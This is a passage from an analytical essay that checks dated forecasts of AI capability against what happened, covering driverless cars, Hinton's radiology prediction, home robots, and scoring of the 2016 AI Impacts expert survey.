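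Studies of language models have so far found effects on employment only among young workers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They grouped occupations by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages within the same firms. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

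Studies with other designs found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear break in how fast Americans were moving between occupations in the 33 months since the release.

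These results can all be true, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force and firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The payroll result is the most suggestive of an effect. Comparing within firms controls for shocks that hit a whole company, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that companies had hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and would have cut back anyway.

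We can't learn much from any of this about what the machines can do. Levy and Murnane describe a repairman who came to fix an ice-maker in 2003 and apologised that the work order had no street address. He blamed a new call centre in Costa Rica, but speech-recognition software had taken the call. American operators had done that job in 1990, and someone counting them could not have told whether software or workers in Costa Rica had replaced them.

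Employment can also hold up after machines become able to do a task. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, yet the number of American tellers kept rising for years, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Frey and Osborne listed other reasons automation may be delayed, including cheap labour, regulation and public resistance. Because employment depends on cost, law and demand as well as capability, a level or falling job count doesn't by itself show whether a forecast of capability was right.

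### Autor's revisions

Autor has changed his position several times since 2003, each time putting less weight on a fixed list of tasks safe from automation. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he still called the obstacles to automating adaptability, common sense and creativity "immense". He accused journalists and experts of exaggerating how far machines replace people and ignoring how far machines help them. But he also took seriously machines that learn from examples, which his 2003 definition had left out.

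By 2022 Autor had stopped treating the task model as a guide to what would come next. In a review of four decades of economic thinking, Autor (2022) placed the division into routine and nonroutine tasks in an earlier period and called the current one an era of "Artificial Intelligence uncertainty". Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* also highlights this label. He declined to forecast the outcome because he thought it depended on choices people had yet to make. Two years later he said that AI is good at acquiring tacit knowledge.

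Autor has since moved from asking which tasks machines can do to asking what makes a worker's knowledge valuable. In *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (2024), he says the knowledge has to achieve something people want, which card tricks usually don't, and it has to be scarce. Skills that everyone has fail the second condition even if they are hard to codify, which helps explain why cleaners earn little although no machine can replace them.

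This leads to a prediction about wages that does not follow from the old classification. If a machine takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify, and pay can rise while employment falls. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that if the machine instead takes over the hardest parts, more people can do the remaining work, and the new arrivals push wages down.

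Taxi driving illustrates the second case. In 2003 Autor and his co-authors mentioned that on-board computers direct taxis, which they treated as a small routine part of a nonroutine job. Knowing the streets was also the part that took longest to learn. Once a phone could plan the route, many more people could drive passengers for money, so automating the most expert part of the work could increase the number of drivers.

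## Driving, radiology and housework

People in some American cities can now use their phones to call a taxi that has no driver. Driving, reading medical scans and doing housework are among the few tacit skills for which we can compare dated forecasts with a working system. All three cases depend on reliability, meaning how rarely a machine fails at a task it can already do. A car shows it can drive itself by crossing a city once, but people will pay to ride in it only if it can do so a million times.

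### From the desert to the city

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. To speed this up, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, organised races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles entered a race across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best travelled about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the race to the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to merge, park and take turns at junctions among other robots and human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course of about 60 miles.

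Anyone who extrapolated from seven miles of desert to city streets in under four years would have expected driverless taxis soon. Google hired leading members of the winning teams, and its car carried a blind man alone through Austin in 2015. Company leaders gave dates:

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of greater Phoenix in October 2020 |
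| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Argo AI, the firm Ford had backed to build the system, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
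| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Brin and General Motors were each about three years too early, if a service in one city or suburb counts. Simon's chess forecast, by comparison, was 30 years too early. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was much worse than Brin's or General Motors', because it was about scale. All three driving forecasts came from companies with investors to impress, so the dates may have been earlier than the companies' engineers privately expected.

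### Why rare events set the date

Human drivers rarely have serious crashes. Waymo publishes crash rates for human drivers in the places where its cars operate, and it estimates that they have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, or one in about 4.8 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 400 years on average. The 60-mile race in 2007 could show that a car was able to drive in traffic, but it was far too short to show how often the car would have a serious crash.

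Engineers therefore had to prepare cars for situations that hardly ever occur. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and that each kind turns up once in ten million miles on average. A car then meets some odd situation every thousand miles. If its engineers fix each kind after seeing it once, progress looks like this:

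| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds of situation seen | Average distance to one it has not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1,100 miles |
| 10 million | 63% | 2,700 miles |
| 50 million | 99.3% | 148,000 miles |

After ten million miles, the car still meets a situation it hasn't seen before every 2,700 miles, which is barely better than at the start. Real roads are worse than this because some situations are much rarer than others, and the rarest stay unseen for longest. Simulation helps because engineers can vary a situation thousands of times, but someone has to think of the situation first.

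Two crashes show how self-driving cars that could handle ordinary traffic well still failed in unusual situations. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and wasn't designed to allow for pedestrians outside crossings. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging.

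Proving that a car is safe enough also takes a long time. If a system has run without a single failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials. To show that a driverless car causes fewer serious injuries than people do, a company with a perfect record would therefore need:

Miles required: 3 ÷ 0.21 per million ≈ 14 million

Early in 2023, Waymo reported results for its first million miles without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, put the total at 7.14 million miles by the end of October. That was still only half of what Waymo needed. Deaths are even rarer, and in 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show that its death rate was no higher than that of American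 drivers.

Waymo opened to the public in 2020 without such proof, relying on simulations, track tests and over 20 million miles with a person at the wheel. Its cars could stop and request help from a remote worker, which let the company operate before its software could handle everything. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such requests in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per thousand miles. That is about four requests per hundred rides. The forecasters of 2015 rarely mentioned remote help, which makes the task easier because the car doesn't need to resolve every rare event if it can recognise one and stop safely.

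### How safe and how common driverless cars are now

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15. These include crashes on Levy and Murnane's left turn across traffic.

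The figures come from Waymo, but the company takes its crash data from reports that federal law requires, and other researchers can download the data. Its staff have also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crash that driverless cars have, gives an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The reduction has stayed about the same while the mileage has grown 38-fold. In the peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, serious injuries were 85% less common than for human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

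One reason for doubt is that people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. Another reason is that the average human driver may have an old car without automatic braking. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

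A harder problem is that the comparison covers only the roads Waymo has chosen. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo's main cities get no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The evidence is strong that a machine can drive more safely than people under those conditions, but it does not yet cover rural roads in winter.

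Waymo has grown fast since the launch, but from a low base. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that it served 14 cities. Yet Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and at that rate they cover in about 45 minutes the total distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

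Rare events explain less of this second delay. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter carried no passenger. Alphabet's "Other Bets", which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on $372 million of revenue in that quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo also needs permission for each new area, and in August California's regulator allowed it to expand across 18 counties. Reliability still matters, since Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026. But its cars crash far less often than human drivers, so losses this large also point to problems of cost and demand. Narayanan's point that adoption is slow even after a breakthrough fits the years since 2020 better than the years before.

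### Hinton's two claims about radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), though he added that it might take ten (by 2026).

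The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling. He later separated the remark into a prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, and a recommendation, that medical schools should act on it. Hinton knew a great deal about AI but much less about medical training. In 2025 he said that he had been talking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). That fairly describes his prediction, but not his advice to stop training radiologists.

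Hinton's advice was bad, because demand for radiologists grew faster than supply, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A Yale team counted 34,328 practising radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology, using different data, reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The population grew too, and the Yale team found that the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. Radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the shortage would have begun to worsen in about 2021, the earliest date in his forecast.

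### What software can read

The prediction about images was more accurate, at least in its narrow form. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, which in 2017, a year after Hinton spoke, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models.

Most of those models looked for one finding in one type of image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points when researchers tested a model on images from a different hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding, because both appear as bright streaks. As with driving, the software did well on common cases and badly on those that were rare in its training data.

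Earlier software for reading mammograms had already taught American clinics to be cautious about good test results. Regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 it was helping to read about 74% of mammograms. In trials, radiologists had done better with it than without it. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Mousa thinks one reason was that doctors became less vigilant when the software marked nothing. Counting the hospitals that used the software would not have revealed that deployment had come before the capability.

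The best evidence on current software is a Swedish trial reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

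| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

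The trial was designed mainly to measure the second row, cancers that appear between screenings, because these tend to be dangerous. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything up to 20% more as no worse, so AI met that standard but was not shown to be better. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. The improvement held for invasive cancers, which makes it less likely that the software mostly found harmless ones.

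Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, but the trial tested deep learning together with radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing staff, because at least one person still read every image. According to Knowable Magazine, Hinton was right about software matching or exceeding doctors at reading images. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes his view and rejects it. Hinton's ten-year date was about right for screening mammograms and some other common scans, but probably too early for the full range of images a radiologist reads in a day.

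### Why the job survived

Even perfect software for reading scans would have left radiologists with much of their work. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching, among other things. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their time reading scans.

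A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Take 100 hours of radiologists' work, of which 36 go on reading, and suppose that AI cuts all reading by 44%, as it did for Swedish mammograms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025:

Hours after AI: 64 + (36 × 0.56) ≈ 84
Hours after caseloads grow by 25%: 84 × 1.25 ≈ 105

Hospitals would need slightly more radiologists than before, even if AI helped with every kind of scan. Reading scans faster and more cheaply can increase the number that doctors order. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, and doctors ordered many more of them.

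American law and insurance also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor gives the final reading. Some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine. He argues that if a job so exposed to AI is thriving, other jobs are probably safe too. But the law protects radiologists by requiring them to do the final reading. Programmers and translators have no equivalent protection, so the survival of radiologists is weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

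### Housework

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published one of the more careful forecasts about home robots. In September 2016, Stone, Brooks and colleagues wrote in *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* that cheap, safe robot arms had set off a new wave of research on handling objects. They expected the results to be usable in the home "perhaps around 2025". Their other reasons for optimism were better chips, cheap depth cameras, and the chance to pool data from many homes.

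Robots did reach homes at about that time. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in houses where it had never trained. The model did better when its training data covered more homes, and with about 100 homes it performed nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test home itself. The pooling of data that Stone and colleagues mentioned was an important part of the method and mattered more than any new robot arm.

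The best measured result from unfamiliar homes in 2026 is still from Sunday's Memo robot, which folded about 15 garments a session. At the speed the company measured in the summer, a session would take 34 minutes, and remote workers would have controlled the robot for about eight minutes out of nearly 70 hours. This is an impressive record for one task, but Sunday collected it on its own robot, and folding laundry that somebody has already dried and put in front of the robot is one of the easier parts of housework.

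Results over many tasks are weaker. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, researchers tested robot software on 50 household jobs, including cooking and putting things away, in a detailed simulation. The winning team scored 26%, with credit for partly finished jobs. That result is a year old and comes from a simulator, so robots may do better now. Still, it suggests that how well robots fold laundry is a poor guide to how well they do housework in general.

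The least demanding of these forecasts was the most accurate. Stone and colleagues forecast only that robots would be "usable in the home", without saying how many tasks they would do or how fast, and were right to within about a year. The researchers who estimated in 2016 that laundry folding was 5.5 years away made a more demanding forecast, and it was wrong. Moravec, who expected robots to clean bathrooms by 2010, was wrong by much more.

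For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (PLOS ONE, 2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 kinds of housework and care. On average, the experts expected machines to be able to take over 39% of the time spent on a task within ten years. They gave grocery shopping the highest figure, 59%, and physical childcare the lowest, 21%.

Nobody can score these answers until about 2033, but the top-ranked task, shopping, may not be a case of full automation. It comes first largely because people can order food online, and someone still has to pick the goods and deliver them. Unless machines do that too, the work has moved to another person. The experts' backgrounds may also have affected their answers. Japanese men were notably pessimistic, and the researchers connected this with how unequally Japanese couples divide housework. If forecasts depend on experts'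 home lives as well as on the technology, the average of all 65 is less reliable than it seems.

Progress on folding doesn't show that the 39% forecast will prove right. Professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, still describe humanoid robots as experimental, citing their low speed, high cost and limited dexterity. But one of them expects that before 2030 several companies will sell capable robots for warehouses, where firms can control the surroundings.

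### Capability, reliability and deployment

The delays look alike on a calendar, but they had different causes.

| Forecast | Result | Main cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides for the public, 2017 to 2021 | About three years late at best | Reliability |
| A million robotaxis by 2020 | Far too early | Reliability, then deployment |
| AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 | About right for some common scans | Capability on uncommon scans |
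| No need to train radiologists | Wrong | Deployment, and confusing a task with a job |
| Robots fold laundry as well and as fast as people by about 2022 | Still too slow in 2026 | Capability |
| Robot manipulation usable at home around 2025 | About right for a few tasks | None |

Laundry is the clearest case of forecasters misjudging capability, because rare failures hardly matter when folding clothes. Most families would accept a robot that ruined one fold in a hundred. By the same rule as for crashes, a company could show that its robot was at least that good with 300 perfect folds, which would take one robot about 11 hours. The equivalent test for serious injuries on the road would take one car 65 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Since the standard for folding was low and the test was quick, it must have arrived later than forecast because robots could not do it.

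Driving needs the opposite explanation. Cars could already detect the road, steer and merge in 2007, although these are tacit skills that programmers supposedly could not supply. Making failures rare enough took another 13 years. A forecaster who classified driving only by how hard it is to codify would have expected a delay, but for the wrong reason, and could not have distinguished it from the delay in laundry.

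These cases give some support to the claim that people underrate tacit skills, but less than Hinton's and Musk's famous forecasts suggest, because Stone and colleagues were roughly right. Levy and Murnane made the opposite error about driving when they underestimated computers' ability to make a left turn.

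## Surveys that asked researchers to date specific tasks

Comparing Musk's forecasts about cars with Hinton's about scans confuses differences between tasks with differences between forecasters. Asking one group to predict when machines will learn each of many tasks is a better way to find out whether people misjudge the order. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, did this in May and June 2016, in the survey that produced the laundry and Putnam forecasts.

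### Thirty-two tasks, four to a person

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 352 researchers who had published at one of the two main machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do 32 "narrow tasks", each described in a sentence or two. The tasks included transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, beating the best StarCraft players, composing a Top 40 song and working out the laws of physics in a virtual world. Only three needed a robot: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and outrunning the fastest people over 5 km of city streets.

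A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Nobody dated the whole list, because each respondent got only four tasks, picked at random:

Answers per task: 352 × 4 ÷ 32 = 44, or about 22 in each form

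The order of the tasks comes from comparing the answers of small groups of different people, so some of the differences must be due to chance. The order is also coarse, because 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, including those for LEGO, the 5 km race, transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. Respondents may have used "ten years" to mean little more than "not soon, but not far off".

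### What had happened by February 2023

Levermore scored the half of the survey that had asked respondents for years. Levermore counted a milestone as feasible five and a half years after the survey if labs had publicly shown it by February 2023, because a lab may need up to a year to build a system that is already feasible. By that standard, labs had met 10 of the 32 milestones. Some verdicts were judgement calls, so Levermore gave a range of 7 to 15. The respondents' answers implied about nine.

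Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then altered the forecasts to see what would make them worse.

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

Moving all the dates earlier or later made the score worse, so up to 2023 the group as a whole was neither too hopeful nor too cautious. This is better than Simon's and Minsky's past predictions would lead one to expect.

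The score hides some large errors that cancel out in the total. To keep the scoring simple, Levermore rounded each probability down to the last one that respondents had dated. For Python they gave a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, so at five and a half years the forecast counts as 10%. Chances below 10% count as 10% too. After this rounding, 24 milestones have a 10% chance, seven have 50%, and one, winning at poker, has 90%. The score then breaks down as follows:

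Six at 10% that happened: 6 × 0.81 = 4.86
Seven at 50%: 7 × 0.25 = 1.75
The other 19: 19 × 0.01 = 0.19
Brier score: 6.80 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21

Six surprises account for about 70% of the error: writing Python, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining a program's moves in a game, and rebuilding a scene from a short video to show it from a new angle. Four of the seven milestones given even odds had not been reached: folding laundry, beating the best people at Angry Birds and at StarCraft, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes of play. Levermore concluded that text and coding had progressed faster than the group expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

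The evidence on robotics was thin at that point, because only one of the three robot tasks, laundry, was due. The evidence on games depends on the exact wording of the milestones. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft at grandmaster level in 2019, but the milestone required a machine that works from video of the screen and wins half its games against the very best players. Scorers disagree on whether AI has met the Atari milestone, which is to beat professional testers on all Atari games. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark, but Levermore counts it as unmet three years later.

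### Did the group know the order?

Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks to test whether respondents knew which tasks were closer. If they had known nothing about this, the shuffled forecasts should have scored about as well as the real ones. The shuffled forecasts scored much worse, at 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that experts know which areas will progress fastest.

Levermore shuffled the dates only once, though, and says so. One can work out the average over all possible shuffles from the published table. A milestone that happened gets an expected squared gap of about 0.66 from a randomly dealt forecast, and one that did not happen gets about 0.09:

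Average shuffled score: (10 × 0.66 + 22 × 0.09) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.27

The single shuffle therefore scored worse than most would. A typical shuffle worsens the score about as much as assuming every task would take one and a half times as long, so the comparison no longer suggests that the group knew more about order than about timing. With Levermore's rounding, about one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met and gave each the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost matching the experts.

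The rounding partly explains this, since it treats phone banking (six years) and the Putnam (35 years) as equally likely by 2023. Comparing the median dates directly avoids that problem. Pairing each of the 10 milestones that had happened with each of the 22 that had not gives 220 pairs. In 105 of them, the group had given the earlier date to the milestone that happened. In 57 it had given the earlier date to the other milestone, and in 58 the two dates were the same. Leaving out the ties, the group was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the researchers knew a little about the order in 2016.

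### Ten of the tasks in December 2026

Ten years have passed since the survey, so the other half of the answers, the chances of success within ten years, can now be checked too. The table lists ten tasks in three groups. The median dates come from the respondents who gave years, and the chances come from those who gave probabilities.

| Group | Task | Median date | Chance by mid-2026 | Status in December 2026 | Verdict |
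|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to codify | Simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Done by February 2023 | At least 3 years early |
| | Putnam | 2051 | 5% | Done, on the December 2025 exam | About 25 years early |
| | Theorems for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Proofs yes, choosing the theorems unclear | About 40 years early for the proofs |
| Tacit but digital | Translation | 2023 | 50% | Probably done, date unclear | Roughly on time |
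| | High-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Done in 2023 | On time |
| | Bestselling fiction | 2046 | 1% | Unclear | Not due |
| | Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | No known win over the best players | Late |
| Physical | Folding laundry | 2021 | 55% | Still slower than people | At least 5 years late |
| | Any LEGO set | 2026 | 57.5% | Probably not | Probably late |
| | 5 km race | 2026 | 30% | Done over a longer distance | On time |

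Among the tasks that are easiest to codify, Levermore judged the Python task, and the Putnam result is Axiom's. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The theorem milestone also requires the machine to routinely come up with the theorems itself, which is harder to judge because people had posed these problems.

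Forecasts for digital tasks that rely on tacit skill have mostly been accurate. Machines translated ordinary text between major languages well by the late 2010s, but the translation milestone requires them to match a bilingual person on most kinds of text and in most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Levermore judged that they had not done so by February 2023. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the median date of 2023 was probably right to within two or three years. The essay milestone also seems close to its forecast, since OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essay questions. The essay must also "pass plagiarism detectors". A newly written essay would pass a check for copying, but it is unclear whether it would also have to pass a check for AI writing,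 because tools for that barely existed in 2016.

No openly AI-written novel seems to have reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. This is only weak evidence that AI has missed the milestone, which is to write a story "good enough" to get there. Sales also depend on publicity and on whether readers want a book by a machine.

The respondents expected Angry Birds to be the first of the ten tasks to become feasible, and gave it a 90% chance within ten years. In the game, a player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult, and the milestone is to beat the best human players on new levels. Levermore found no program that had done this by 2023, so the milestone was at least two and a half years late. The task may still have been feasible by the survey's definition, since a well-funded lab that spent a year on it might have succeeded long ago. Nobody can check, because the large labs had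 moved on to other problems and left Angry Birds to small teams in an annual competition.

Among the physical tasks, the robots of 2026 fold clothes reliably but too slowly. Epoch AI still rated furniture assembly as early research at the start of the year, so it is unlikely that any robot can build every LEGO set, including the large ones with thousands of small parts. Robots have done better at running. In April 2026 the organisers of a half-marathon for robots in Beijing reported that a humanoid made by the Chinese company Honor had finished in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57. At that pace, 5 km would take about 12 minutes, less than the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds.

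If we count translation as done, labs had achieved five of the ten tasks by mid-2026 and had apparently failed at three that the respondents had thought more likely than not. The respondents had given each of the three failures better odds than any of the five successes. Their Brier score on these eight tasks is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. But the ten tasks are not a random sample. The Putnam and laundry are on the list partly because their outcomes differed so much from the forecasts, and a fair score would need verdicts on all 32 tasks.

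The groups fit the claim that people underrate skills they can't put into words. The forecasts were too pessimistic about the tasks easiest to codify, about right for most of the digital tasks that rely on tacit skill, and mostly too optimistic about the physical ones.

Whether the table supports the idea that forecasters underrate tacit skill depends on how one groups the tasks. Building a LEGO set is among the most codified tasks in the table, because every set comes with instructions a novice can follow, yet it is probably later than forecast. Nobody can write instructions for finding a proof, so the Putnam and the theorems belong with the tacit tasks, and they came decades earlier than forecast. Grouped this way, the table doesn't support the idea and suggests that forecasters overrated the difficulty of some tacit tasks.

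Whether a task needs a robot explains the errors better, since every task that came earlier than forecast was digital. This explanation is also incomplete, because the race came on time and Angry Birds, a digital task, came late. Engineers can rehearse running millions of times in simulation and score each attempt by speed and falls, which is unusual for a physical skill. A crumpled shirt or a box of loose bricks is much harder to simulate. This difference is closer to Wei's argument about checking and practice than to Polanyi's about rules.

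### How the dates moved in later surveys

If forecasters notice which way they erred, their answers in later surveys should correct for it. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in late 2019 that used answers from 296 researchers and repeated 18 of the 2016 tasks. The new group gave earlier dates for 13 of them. The dates changed most for tasks in mathematics and writing.

| Task | Change in the 50% date, 2016 to 2019 |
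|---|---|
| Putnam | 29 years earlier |
| Bestselling fiction | 25 years earlier (2059 to 2034) |
| Theorems for top journals | 12 years earlier |
| Angry Birds | 2 years later |

These changes are more impressive because the 2019 question was stricter. It asked when a lab would achieve the task and make the result public, not just when one could achieve it. In mathematics, the researchers had begun to correct an error that would not be obvious for another six years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change for fiction reflected the quick improvement in language models since 2017.

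The same survey contains one of the clearest examples of a task being achieved within months of a forecast that put it years away. The 2016 answers imply a 50% chance of AI mastering all the Atari games by late 2033. The 2019 group moved this nine years earlier, to 2024, and DeepMind announced a system that did it five or six months after they answered. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 2022. The forecasts implied about four, but chance could explain the difference.

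AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 took part, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. On average, they moved one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the rounds, the expected wait shrank by a little over two years.

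Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks made in 2016 with those made in 2022 and 2023. The predicted dates moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three, even though AI had improved in the meantime. One reason may be that respondents habitually answer "ten years", which meant 2026 in the 2016 survey and 2033 in the 2023 survey. In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years, so the forecasts put many tasks about as far off as before.

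The dates also depend on the statistical method. To get one date from hundreds of answers, researchers fit a curve to each person's three numbers and then combine the curves. Both steps take judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Grace and colleagues average the curves, so a few people with very late dates can make the result later. Zhang and colleagues limit this effect by taking the median of the numbers that define the curves. For the 2016 survey, the date for bestselling fiction is 2046 using the median answer of those who gave years, and 2059 using Zhang and colleagues' method.

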